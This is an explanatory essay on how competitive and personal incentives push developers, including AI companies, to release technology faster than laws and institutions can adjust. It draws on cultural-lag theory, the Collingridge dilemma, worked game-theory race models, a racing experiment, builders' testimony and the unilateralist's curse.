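# Why incentives to deploy powerful technology quickly can outrun what society can safely absorb

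## What does it mean for a technology to outrun society?

A technology outruns society when people adopt it faster than laws, institutions and habits can adjust to the harm it does. Scholars have described this pattern for about a century, in factory machinery, biotechnology and, more recently, the internet and artificial intelligence (AI). The usual explanation is that those who release a powerful product early collect the gains, while much of the harm falls on other people and the rules to limit it come later. Social media is the most cited example, and there is disagreement about whether advanced AI is repeating the pattern.

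OpenAI, an American AI company, released its chatbot ChatGPT to the public in late 2022. It reached 100 million users within two months, compared with two and a half years for Instagram and four and a half for Facebook, according to Tekla Emborg's Verfassungsblog article *The EU's Pacing Problem* (2023). A researcher outside the company would ordinarily need more than two months to design a study of how regular use affects pupils or patients, run it and publish the result. Governments responded after people had already adopted the chatbot. *Rethinking technology regulation in the age of AI risks* (Currie, Schlagwein and colleagues, 2025) recounts that it spread through education, law and healthcare within months, that Italy temporarily banned it over privacy, and that the European Union hurried its negotiations on an AI law.

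Deployment means putting a technology into use outside the group that built it, whether through public release, sale or use inside a company. A laboratory that hands its new model to the firm's own sales department has deployed it, even if no customer ever sees it. Absorption is the process by which laws, institutions, norms, skills and defences adjust enough to keep a technology's harms tolerable. Legislation is only part of this process. A teacher who redesigns an exam so that pupils cannot have a chatbot take it for them also contributes. People disagree about what is tolerable, so the end of absorption is much harder to date than a product launch.

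An externality is a harm or benefit that a decision brings to people who didn't make it. Factory smoke is the textbook example of a harmful one, and one person's vaccination, which also protects the neighbours, is a beneficial one. A new technology usually brings both kinds.

### Two speeds

Harm accumulates when a technology is released faster than society adjusts to it. The amount depends on both the speed of release, which can be measured in new users per month, and the speed of adjustment. People easily miss this when they complain only that lawmakers are slow.

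Suppose a product does its users some harm and an effective rule takes two years to come into force. If the product grows steadily at the rate that took Facebook to 100 million users, people will have spent about 44 million person-years using it before the rule arrives. If it grows as ChatGPT did and then levels off at 100 million users, the total is about 190 million person-years, more than four times as much exposure with the same delay in lawmaking. These totals rest on simple assumptions and don't estimate actual harm, since exposure to a harmless product does none. They also include the time in which people enjoyed any benefits of the product, and a slower release would have taken some of that time away.

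### Ogburn, Collingridge and Marchant

In 1922, the American sociologist William Ogburn argued that the parts of a culture change at different rates. In his account, machines, factories and other material things change first, and the laws, customs and institutions suited to them follow years or decades later. He called this delay cultural lag, and the time in between a period of maladjustment, when old rules persist in conditions they no longer fit.

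Ogburn tested the idea on industrial accidents in the United States. When people worked with hand tools, accidents were few and the common law of negligence handled them fairly well, because the injured could sue whoever was at fault. Machinery made accidents more common. Meanwhile, courts developed defences that freed employers from liability, for example when a fellow worker's carelessness had caused the injury. Ogburn judged that the need for workmen's compensation, which pays the injured almost automatically, arose between 1850 and 1870. Most industrial states had such a system by about 1915, so the lag was roughly half a century. Applying later accident rates to census figures, he estimated that about 300,000 men died in industrial accidents between 1870 and 1910, and that another 9 million injuries kept men from work for at least four weeks.

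Ogburn admitted that the accident rate for the early decades was a guess, and many of those accidents would have happened under any law. The delay in adopting compensation laws mainly affected who paid for injuries. Employers chose the machines, but workers and their families bore most of the cost when someone was hurt, so the case illustrates an externality as well as a lag. Compensation laws shifted part of that cost to employers.

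In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, an early figure in science and technology studies, argued that a young technology is easy to control, but nobody yet knows enough about its harms to justify controlling it. He wrote that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). This is the Collingridge dilemma. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that control becomes harder partly because people and institutions arrange their behaviour around the technology, and those with a stake in keeping it then resist change. Collingridge did not think the dilemma hopeless and recommended, among other things, keeping several technical options open. Genus and Stirling draw out the implication that a system of many small units is easier to redirect than one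 with a few very large units.

The pacing problem is the tendency of technology to change faster than the law that governs it. In *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011), Gary Marchant, a legal scholar at Arizona State University, argued that technology was accelerating while legislatures, regulators and courts were, if anything, slowing down. He expected this to leave some problems with obsolete rules and others with no meaningful oversight at all. The EU's AI law came close to being obsolete while still in draft. Emborg's Verfassungsblog article recounts that the Commission's 2021 proposal covered AI systems built for specific purposes and did not define general-purpose AI, and that in the last weeks of negotiation in 2023 the parties were still contesting how to treat the most capable models.

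Writers often mention Collingridge and Marchant together, but the problems they describe need different solutions. A parliament that could legislate in a week would solve Marchant's problem but not Collingridge's, because in the first week nobody would know what to forbid.

### Does technology simply arrive?

For a hundred years, critics have objected that Ogburn's account treats machines as if they came from outside society. People pay for machines, design them and decide when to launch them, and laws on property, patents and liability affect all of those choices. Allport raised this objection in his 1924 review, *Social Change*. He praised the treatment of cultural lag as brilliant and convincing, but found that Ogburn treated culture as something separate from human action.

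The social scientist Sheila Jasanoff calls the story that technology advances faster than regulators can respond the "law-lag narrative." The New Atlantis' *How the State Built This AI Moment* traces this narrative at least to the economist Thorstein Veblen in the early twentieth century, and finds the same logic in today's alarms about AI. Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* similarly complains that politicians and computer scientists speak of AI as an independent force that is fundamentally out of control, whereas most academic specialists hold that societies shape their technologies.

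Ogburn had a partial answer. He granted that beliefs and institutions sometimes change first, and that with a great deal of planning people could prepare the adjustment in advance. But people adopted steam power because it saved labour, not to suit a moral doctrine or a form of government, and the growth of cities and the changes in family life came afterwards. The political theorist Langdon Winner took a middle position in his essay "Do Artifacts Have Politics?" (*Daedalus*, 1980). He accepted that social and economic forces shape technology, but thought that this view, taken literally, would imply that technical things do not matter at all.

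The gap between the two speeds remains, but the objection changes what we ask about it. Demos Helsinki, a Finnish think tank, describes the development of a technology as a string of choices. If that is right, people have reasons for releasing a technology as quickly as they do. We can ask who those people are and whether different rules would have led them to choose a different date.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

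People who say technology is outrunning society may mean that institutions adjust later than technology changes (the lag claim), that private incentives push builders to release sooner than would be best for society (the incentive claim), or that builders see all this and go ahead anyway (the foresight claim). Any of these could be true without the others. For example, a public agency with no profit motive could release something for which no rules exist, and a firm could rush out a harmful product in good faith.

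The two claims also call for different remedies. Emborg, writing for Verfassungsblog, suggests closing the gap by speeding up oversight or slowing down development and deployment. If only the lag claim is true, faster oversight may be enough. If the incentive claim is also true, firms will still gain by staying ahead of a faster regulator, which strengthens the case for changing those incentives or slowing the firms directly.

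The natural evidence for the lag claim is the dates when use became widespread, when the harm became visible, and when an adjustment that worked took effect. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) collects more general evidence, such as the exponential growth of computing power alongside the slowing of legislatures and courts. This evidence establishes that technology moved quickly and lawmakers slowly, but specific cases are needed to establish that any particular harm went uncontained.

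In any particular case, it is hard to decide when society should have adjusted. Ogburn could date the need for workmen's compensation only to a twenty-year span, and he warned that an unadopted reform does not prove a lag, since many proposed reforms are bad. According to *Theoretical inertia in American sociology*, the concept of lag let social scientists take sides on social questions while appearing to measure something. Comparing countries reduces the problem but does not remove it. Germany had a compensation plan in 1884, so Americans in 1900 already had an example to follow.

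Some scholars deny the lag, or deny that it matters much. Frank Easterbrook, an American judge, argued in 1996 that general legal principles suffice for new technology and that a special law for computers made as little sense as a "law of the horse". Currie and colleagues reply that AI is too opaque and too changeable for general principles to suffice. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) sides with Easterbrook and presents the demand for new rules as one stage of a recurring cycle, in which people marvel at an invention, then fear it, then regulate it. On this view, existing property and criminal law can handle new inventions as well as it handled earlier ones.

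Ogburn's accidents are a fair test of that position because general law was in place throughout, and it did badly. In the first decade of the twentieth century, insurers in New York reported paying out on one injury in eight, even after the state had amended its liability law. A single case from the age of steam does not settle the matter for software, but it does show that a law can apply to a harm without containing it, and only containing the harm counts as absorption.

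Even if society does lag behind technology, the lag might be a good thing. *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) credits the best-known formulation of the lag to the writer Larry Downes, who argued in 2009 that technology changes exponentially while social, economic and legal systems change incrementally. Downes mostly welcomed this. If a technology does far more good than harm, slow lawmaking may benefit everyone, so a lag is not by itself a reason to worry.

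The incentive claim supplies the reason, and it is harder to prove. It compares the release date a builder picks with the date that would be best if everyone's gains and losses counted. The two dates are the same if the builder bears all the losses and collects all the gains. To prove the claim, one has to show that an early release harmed outsiders more than it helped them, and that the builder would have waited, or tested more, if it had to pay for the harm. Evidence that the release hurt people is not enough, because it may also have helped people who paid nothing for it.

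The most useful evidence comes from cases where the duty to pay for harm shifted, as it did when workers' compensation laws made employers pay for injuries. These laws spread from five American states at the start of 1912 to 32 in 1917. Over the same years, the frequency of accidents fell by about half, and their severity by about a quarter, in a group of iron and steel plants that made up around a quarter of the industry. Ogburn thought the laws had helped because accidents now reduced profits, but he didn't give them all the credit, since firms also had their own reasons to keep good workers from being injured. The episode concerns care in running machines that were already installed. It makes the mechanism plausible but doesn't show how strongly it affects when firms launch a technology.

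The evidence for the foresight claim is documentary: internal research, warnings from staff, public statements, and above all their dates relative to the decision to release. Collingridge's argument gives the builder some defence, since a builder cannot have ignored the social effects of a young technology if nobody could know them. But some people know more than others, which weakens this defence. Demos Helsinki notes that the early consequences may be unknown to everyone or known only to those closest to the development work, and these two situations call for very different judgements. A builder who cannot predict a particular harm may also know quite well that untested products tend to cause some harm.

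Proof that a company foresaw harm from a product also would not show why the company released it. The company may have expected the benefits to outweigh the harm, its managers may have stood to gain personally, or it may have believed that a rival would release something similar the next month anyway.

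## Why does competition make developers release early?

A company that holds a product back for testing loses some months of sales. If a rival is close behind, the company may also lose customers who buy the rival's product and never switch. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists other advantages of being first, such as patents and an early hold on scarce hardware, data and researchers. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps explain how these advantages can lead firms to release products that all of them would have preferred to test first.

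### Two firms and six months of testing

Suppose two firms have built similar products. Each can test for six months or ship now, and neither knows what the other will do. The table gives invented profits in millions of dollars, after subtracting each firm's own share of the harm. The harm to the public is the rest of that harm, minus any benefit people get from having the product sooner.

| | Firm A's profit | Firm B's profit | Harm to the public | Profits minus harm |
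|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both test | 50 | 50 | 0 | 100 |
| A ships, B tests | 75 | 10 | 60 | 25 |
| A tests, B ships | 10 | 75 | 60 | 25 |
| Both ship | 40 | 40 | 120 | −40 |

If B tests, A earns 75 by shipping and 50 by testing. If B ships, A earns 40 by shipping and 10 by testing. Shipping is better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both ship. Each earns 40 instead of the 50 it would have earned if both had tested, and the public suffers harm of 120 that testing would have prevented. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party's best choice, whatever the other does, leaves both worse off than if they had cooperated. A promise to test alone wouldn't prevent this, because a firm that expected its rival to keep the promise would gain 25 by breaking its own.

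The firms lose because they compete. A single owner of both products would test them even if it cared nothing for the public, because it would earn 100 by testing and only 85 or 80 otherwise. The public's loss is an externality, which the firms would ignore even if they stopped competing.

A prisoner's dilemma between firms can also be good for everyone else. Askell and colleagues give the example of a price war, in which firms drive down one another's profits and customers pay less. If each early release brought the public a net benefit of 60 instead of a harm of 60, the best outcome in the table would be for both firms to ship.

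### Changing one number at a time

Suppose a firm that ships alone gets 45 instead of 75, perhaps because customers distrust an untested product when a tested one is coming. If B tests, A now does better by testing too, because it gets 50 rather than 45. If B ships, A still does better by shipping. This is an assurance game, also called a stag hunt, in which each party prefers to hold back if it is confident that the others will too. The game has two stable outcomes, one where both firms test and one where both ship, and both firms prefer the first.

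The firms may not both test, however. If A thinks B will test with probability *p*, A expects 50*p* + 10(1 − *p*) from testing and 45*p* + 40(1 − *p*) from shipping. Testing is better only if *p* is above six-sevenths, or about 86%. Two firms that both want to test could therefore both ship because each has a modest doubt that the other will test. If a firm that tests alone earned 30 instead of 10, the threshold would fall to two-thirds.

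If any firm that ships in the original table must pay 40 in damages, shipping alone earns 35, less than the 50 from testing, and shipping alongside the rival earns nothing, less than the 10 from testing. Both firms then test, whatever they expect of each other. Any damages above 30 are enough, even though each product does 60 in harm, and damages between 25 and 30 produce an assurance game. A manager who cared about harm to strangers more than half as much as about the firm's own money would also choose to test, even without damages.

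Repetition can also encourage firms to test. Suppose the firms expect to face the original choice again with each new product, and each will test until the other ships instead, then ship in every later round. A firm that ships first gains 25 once but loses 10 in every later round. Continuing to test is worthwhile if the chance of another round is always at least five in seven. Askell and colleagues point out that very rapid progress in AI would make the contest more like a single game, because a firm that got far enough ahead might have little to fear from retaliation.

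### Racing to finish first

In the two-firm example, both firms have something to sell whatever happens. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which only the first team to finish succeeds, and each team decides how much safety to give up to win. That race is to build the first very powerful AI rather than to launch a product, but skipping tests saves time in both cases.

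Each team in their model has a capability, a random number between zero and a maximum called μ. It chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's level of safety is the probability that its AI works as intended, so a team that wins with a safety of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster. When μ is large, capability mostly decides the race, because cutting safety can add at most one point to a team's score.

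A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. Enmity ranges from 0, where the team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A team can have a high *e* without hating its rivals, for example if it is a company that expects to go bankrupt if it loses.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing only its own. In the simplest case, nobody knows any team's capability, even their own. A small cut in safety then raises a team's chance of winning by the size of the cut divided by μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth the safety level times *e*. But with *n* equally placed teams, the team would have won one race in *n* anyway, and in those races the cut only adds danger. The gain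 and the loss balance when safety equals μ/(*en*), so the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(*en*), or zero if μ is at least *en*.

In the formula, enmity matters because it raises the value of beating a rival. The number of teams matters because an extra team makes each one less likely to win without cutting corners, so each has less to lose by cutting them. The table below applies Armstrong and colleagues' formulas to a race with μ = 2.

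| Chance of disaster | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowing how capable teams are raises the danger because it tells them when a risk is worth taking. A team that knows it is weak also knows that it can win only by cutting safety. When everyone's capability is public, the leader cuts safety to stay ahead of the runner-up. Suppose the leader's capability is 0.2 higher than the runner-up's. The runner-up can overtake only by choosing a safety level at least 0.2 below the leader's. With an enmity of 1, doing so is worthwhile until the leader has cut its own safety to 0.2. The leader therefore wins with an 80% chance of disaster. With a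 smaller lead, it would keep even less safety.

These effects have exceptions. If skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability, extra teams can make the race safer because a weak team is less likely to win. With μ at 4 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 4.7% to 4.0%. If skill matters little and enmity is low, the race can also be safer when teams know everyone's capability rather than only their own. These percentages don't estimate real risks, since nobody has measured μ or *e* for any actual race.

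The finding about knowledge also depends on teams choosing their level of safety only once. If they can respond to each other over time, secrecy may do harm, because a firm can't respond to a rival speeding up if it hasn't noticed. Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a slower pace. Real companies can hide their progress by not releasing it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) also models a race over time, in which a firm's internal progress becomes visible, and starts to produce profit and risk, only when the firm deploys it after a delay.

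### Does danger slow the racers down?

Developers may rush to release even if they believe a disaster would ruin them too. Standard investment theory recommends waiting when results are volatile and mistakes are costly, but *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that this advice fails in a race to build AI of general, human-like ability. If a catastrophe would hit every developer regardless of who caused it, it counts equally against going first and going second, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. The risk cancels out completely only if the catastrophe is equally likely whoever goes first. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the danger depends on the winner's own precautions, which gives teams a reason to keep some of them.

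Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, tried to separate the effect of competition from the effect of companies ignoring the risks they impose on one another. In Gan's model, three AI companies divide their computing power between serving customers, safety research and making their models more capable. A catastrophe at any one of them destroys what all three stood to gain, but each counts only its own share of the extra risk it creates by moving faster. In the main scenario, the companies take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A common rule chosen to maximise their joint gains would extend this to 69 months.

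Catastrophe is more likely when companies race than when they follow the common rule. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, removing the contest closes more than 90% of that gap, even while each company still ignores the risk it imposes on the others. If the chance is 25%, removing the contest closes 69% of the gap. The contest accounts for less of the gap if companies first stop ignoring the risk to others. Averaged over both orders, its share is 65% in the first case and 44% in the second.

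These results support the idea that rivalry and externalities are separate causes of haste, but they are weaker evidence about how much each contributes. Gan assumed that racing companies would put half of their computing power into capability research, then adjusted the strength of the contest until they did. Any speed that the other forces in the model couldn't explain was therefore attributed to the contest.

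Gan also found that the companies would slow to the common pace if they all published their findings immediately. If everyone shares the research itself, nobody can get ahead. Gan notes that in practice companies publish late and keep some of their research private. Gan's finding is consistent with Armstrong and colleagues' warning about knowledge, which concerned teams knowing how capable their rivals are. A team with that knowledge can see that it is behind but gets no help catching up.

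### When racing is harmless or useful

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, asked when racing would leave developers worse off than if they had all been careful. In their model, developers advance over many rounds towards a large prize and collect smaller benefits on the way. Safe developers pay for precautions and move at a speed of 1. Unsafe developers skip this expense and move faster, but may suffer a setback that wipes out their gains. The researchers call the model evolutionary because developers tend to copy whoever is doing well instead of calculating their best strategy.

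Suppose the prize is close and much larger than the benefits along the way, and unsafe developers move 1.5 times as fast as safe ones. If everyone is unsafe, they reach the prize that much faster but keep it only if they avoid a setback. The whole group therefore does better by racing as long as the risk of a setback is below one-third. In general, the threshold is 1 − 1/*s*, where *s* is an unsafe developer's speed relative to a safe one's.

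Unsafe behaviour continues to spread well beyond that point. An unsafe developer wins the whole prize against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one, while a safe developer wins half against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. Over one meeting with each kind of rival, the unsafe developer wins one and a half prizes and the safe developer wins half a prize, before allowing for speed and setbacks. With those included, safe behaviour spreads only when the risk is above 1 − 1/(3*s*), or about 78% at a speed of 1.5.

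Han and colleagues distinguish three zones. Below a risk of 33%, developers race and are better off for it, so a rule against racing would make them worse off. Between 33% and 78%, they race even though they would all do better by being careful, so a rule helps. Above 78%, they are careful without a rule. As more developers join the race, the middle zone grows until the zone of voluntary care disappears.

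If the prize is a long way off, the benefits developers collect along the way matter more than speed. An unsafe developer who is caught loses that round's benefit, so the chance of being caught becomes important. Careful developers tend to do well in this kind of race. Han and colleagues find that developers can even be too cautious when setbacks are unlikely. Encouraging them to take more risks would then raise the average payoff.

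But that average covers only the developers in the race. Han and colleagues also examined setbacks that spread from one developer to the others, and their conclusions about a short race still held. The average leaves out harm to the public, which is like deleting the column of harm in the two-firm example. A race in which developers benefit from speed could therefore be bad for society as a whole if enough of the damage falls on outsiders. Outsiders might also gain from having the technology sooner.

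### People playing the race

In 2024 and 2025, Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people online to play a race of this kind for money (*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, 2026). They played in pairs, each acting as a company competing for technological supremacy. In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned more immediately, with 2.4 points against a Safe rival and 2 against an Unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for Safe.

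The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. A winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The risk grew with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In a race of average length, two players who always chose Safe could expect 59 points each. Two who always chose Unsafe could expect about 61 points each in the 10% group, 27 in the 60% group and 7 in the 90% group.

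After exclusions, the main analysis covered 2,888 decisions by 338 people, all from the second round onwards. Players chose Unsafe 64% of the time in the 10% group and 56% of the time in both the 60% and 90% groups, although the researchers had predicted more caution at 90% than at 60%. They had also expected a player's general willingness to gamble, measured by a choice among six lotteries, to predict Unsafe choices, but it didn't.

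These results don't fit the 2019 thresholds well. At a speed of 1.5, each of the three groups would fall in a different zone, so players in the 60% and 90% groups should have behaved very differently. The higher rate in the 10% group is in the expected direction, but the researchers added that group later, and about 69% of its players were South African, compared with 23% and 43% in the 60% and 90% groups. However, nationality didn't predict people's choices in their analysis.

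Fernández Domingos and Han found no support for their predictions, so they looked for other patterns. The clearest was that players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so. The odds were 1.8 to 2.4 times as high, depending on the statistical model. In another model, which gave each pair its own starting tendency, the figure fell to about 1.3 and was not quite statistically significant (*p* = 0.057). Some of the apparent copying may therefore come from pairs in which both players were inclined to choose Unsafe anyway.

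The evidence that falling behind made people less careful is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This effect was barely significant (*p* = 0.048), and not significant when the researchers left the player's first-round choice out of the analysis. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those in the lead were estimated to be slightly more likely to choose it again.

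Even a firmer result would be weak evidence about whether AI companies have cut corners under pressure. The players risked a bonus of a few pounds, had two minutes for each decision, and didn't answer to lawyers, customers or employees. A setback hurt only the player who suffered it, so nobody had to decide whether to put the public at risk for profit. Every player also had a rival, so the experiment can't show how often people would have chosen Unsafe without one.

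### When it pays to be careful or late

Competition can also reward safety. Askell and colleagues, who all worked at the AI company OpenAI when they wrote their paper, point out that customers pay less for products they believe are unsafe and that accidents damage a firm's reputation. Courts and regulators can add to these losses. Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, but they don't generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market forces have made firms in established industries bear more of the cost of their failures.

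They expect these pressures to be weaker in AI. Customers can't easily judge how safe a complex model is, and its developers may not know either. The person harmed may not be a customer at all. If a court buys faulty software to estimate whether defendants will reoffend, the errors harm the defendants rather than the court. A company also can't pay more in damages than it has. In the two-firm example, damages of 40 were enough to make both firms test, but if each could pay only 20, shipping would again be the better choice whatever the rival did.

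In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) modelled an industry in which several competing firms build products on one supplier's language model. Competition generally led those firms to invest more in safety than would have maximised the industry's profits. The supplier could still invest too little, because it didn't receive the full value of the safety it created, and this could leave the model they all depended on less safe than it should be.

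A firm can also benefit from coming second. Askell and colleagues note that a follower can learn from the leader's research, see what customers want and wait until the rules are clearer. They cite work arguing that these advantages often outweigh those of going first. Suppose that in the two-firm example, a firm that tests while its rival ships earns 45 instead of 10, because customers leave the rival when its product goes wrong. If the rival ships, the firm now does better by testing, which earns it 45, than by shipping, which earns it 40. If the rival tests, the firm still does better by shipping. One firm therefore ships while the other tests, and the public suffers harm of 60 instead of 120. Trust between the firms no longer helps, because the surer a firm is that its rival will test, the more it can expect to gain by shipping.

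Askell and colleagues accept that a first-mover advantage in AI may be weak or nonexistent, and they present their argument as an analysis of the more pessimistic cases. They also question whether the race has an end. If companies are competing to stay ahead indefinitely, one with a long lead has less reason to trade safety for speed, but companies that are close together still have to hurry.

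## What do builders and users personally gain from speed?

Builders can gain from releasing a product early even if no rival is close behind. An engineer gets to see an idea work, and a founder gets growth to show investors. Users also gain, at least at first.

### What builders get

At a 1954 hearing on whether he could keep his security clearance, J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, described the pleasure of solving a problem. "When you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead and do it," he said (Polenberg's edition of the transcript, *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, 2002). He added that people argue about what to do with it only after they have had their technical success. He was talking about the hydrogen bomb, which he had at first opposed.

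This pleasure is a better explanation for why people build things quickly than for why they release them quickly. A chemist can enjoy making a new compound and then lock it in a cupboard. With software, building and releasing are harder to separate, because engineers often can't tell whether a product works until many people use it.

Credit for a discovery depends more directly on speed. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) note in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that scientists win honours and prizes for being original and first. A researcher who spends six months checking whether a result is dangerous may lose all the credit to someone who doesn't. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies systems such as ChatGPT, received a Nobel Prize in 2024, the year after he began warning the public about AI. He had made money from the work much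 earlier. Fortune (2024) reports that Google paid $44 million for a company he had started and that he then worked at Google for ten years.

Builders gain the most money from speed when their earnings depend on growth. A founder whose shares rise in value with the number of users gives up some of that gain with every month of delay. In 2017 Sean Parker, Facebook's first president, said the people designing the product aimed to consume as much of users' time and conscious attention as possible, according to Axios' *Sean Parker unloads on Facebook*. He said that when someone liked a user's post, the user got a small burst of pleasure and posted more, which brought in more likes.

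Some builders hurry because they distrust everyone else. The economist Raghuram Rajan, a former governor of India's central bank, suggested in a 2026 column in Mint that the heads of the leading AI companies don't trust one another with very powerful systems, and that each feels only they can handle them well. Someone who believes this would see slowing down as irresponsible. Rajan also mentions the thrill of creating a new form of intelligence, the hope of a permanent lead and the pressure to earn back enormous spending on computers. He was inferring these motives from outside the companies.

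A rule that works on one of these motives may have no effect on another. A fine reduces the profit from an early release but not anyone's interest in the problem. A scientific journal could protect a researcher's claim to be first by recording the date of a discovery and publishing the details later. Neither measure would do much to persuade an executive to wait if they think a worse person would otherwise get there first.

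### What their testimony proves

People have reasons to prefer one explanation of their motives over another, and they may not know their motives themselves. Hinton gave two accounts in interviews after he left Google. Fortune (2023) reports that he regretted his life's work and consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have." But he told Lazarus, in an interview for the Spectator, that he didn't really have regrets. He offered the same excuse and added that, until very recently, the benefits had seemed likely to be great.

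Hinton was more consistent about the appeal of the work. According to The Week's *Geoffrey Hinton*, he used to paraphrase Oppenheimer's remark when people asked why he worked on a dangerous technology. Some years before he left Google, he told the philosopher Nick Bostrom that he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that the prospect of discovery was too sweet. His remark to Bostrom is better evidence than an explanation he gave only after becoming famous for his warnings. It still doesn't show whether he would have worked more slowly if he had found the subject dull but important.

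Parker's testimony seems to support only part of the claim that builders see the harm coming and go ahead anyway. He told Axios (2017) that Facebook's inventors consciously understood they were exploiting a weakness in human psychology, "and we did it anyway." But The Week's *Sean Parker is worried Facebook is scrambling kids' brains* reports that he did not predict what Facebook would do to society. Both statements can be true, because he could have known how to keep one person looking at a screen without knowing what would happen when billions of people did so.

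Parker's admission is more credible than an excuse because it made him look bad, but it also made him look clever, since he said a hacker like him would come up with this kind of design. He had also left the company years before. *Facebook Is 'Ripping Apart' Society, Former Executive Warns* (Meyer, 2017) reports similar remorse from Chamath Palihapitiya, who had been in charge of user growth at Facebook. Former insiders who feel guilty are more likely to give such interviews than those who are proud of their work or never think about it, so a few confessions can't show how common the motive was.

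Oppenheimer was effectively on trial when he testified, nearly nine years after the first bomb, and had reason to present his changes of mind as those of any good scientist. FAS's *Transcript of 1954 Oppenheimer Hearing Declassified in Full* also gives an example of a sentence misquoted in the transcript. Such testimony can show that a motive existed and that the speaker recognised it, but to learn how much the motive changed a release date, we would need records from the time of the decision or a comparison with similar builders who had less to gain.

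### The most optimistic builder decides

Releases can come too early even if every builder wants only what is best for the public. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. When several people can each independently take an action that affects everyone, and they disagree about whether it would do good, the action happens if even one of them favours it.

Suppose several laboratories could each release the same product, and releasing it would do more harm than good. Its true value is −1 on some scale, but no laboratory knows this. Each makes its own estimate, which equals the true value plus a random error, and releases the product if that estimate is above zero. The errors follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1, so about two-thirds of them lie between −1 and 1.

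A single laboratory makes this mistake only if its error is greater than 1, which happens about 16% of the time, so it holds back the other 84% of the time. The chance that *N* laboratories all hold back is 0.84 to the power of *N*, and the chance that at least one of them releases is 1 minus that number.

| Laboratories able to release alone | Chance that a harmful product comes out |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
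| 2 | 29% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 5 | 58% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 20 | 97% |

In this example, the laboratory with the highest estimate decides for all of them, even though no laboratory is careless or greedy and their estimates are right on average. Bostrom and colleagues cite Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner who imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859, reportedly saying that a few could do little harm. Many others could have done the same but hadn't. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

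Personal rewards make the unilateralist's curse worse. If the prospect of money or fame leads each laboratory to overrate the product by half a point, the chance that a single laboratory releases it rises from 16% to 31%. With five laboratories, the chance that at least one releases it rises from 58% to 84%. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the group of possible releasers may also already be optimistic, because people who thought a project was a bad idea may have stopped developing the ability to carry it out.

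The model also assumes that each laboratory makes its own mistakes. If they all read the same reports and make the same error, a release is no more likely with five laboratories than with one. But five are also no better than one at noticing the error, so asking the others for their opinion won't help.

A laboratory that understands the curse can correct for it without talking to anyone. If it is about to act while others hold back, that suggests its estimate is too high. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that, if products are as likely to be good as bad and their values vary about as much as the errors do, four laboratories should each release only if its estimate is above 1, rather than above zero. In the example, this reduces the chance of a harmful release from 50% to 9%. The stricter rule also holds back some good products. If the product's true value were +1, all four would hold it back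 about 6% of the time, compared with almost never under the original rule.

History gives some support to people who act alone. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues from Bostrom and colleagues' concession that it isn't at all clear their principle would have improved the past. Much of what we now call progress came from people whose contemporaries disapproved. One of their examples is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, though most people with access presumably thought leaking them was wrong. Bostrom and colleagues reply that we may remember the successes better than the failures. They also suggest that earlier scholars deferred so much to authority that a push towards acting alone did some good, and that scientists today may need it less.

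### "Somebody else would have"

Hinton's excuse can be a good reason to release a product. The effect of releasing it is the difference between what happens if you do and what happens if you don't. If another group is certain to release the same product on the same day, there is no difference, so holding yours back doesn't protect anyone.

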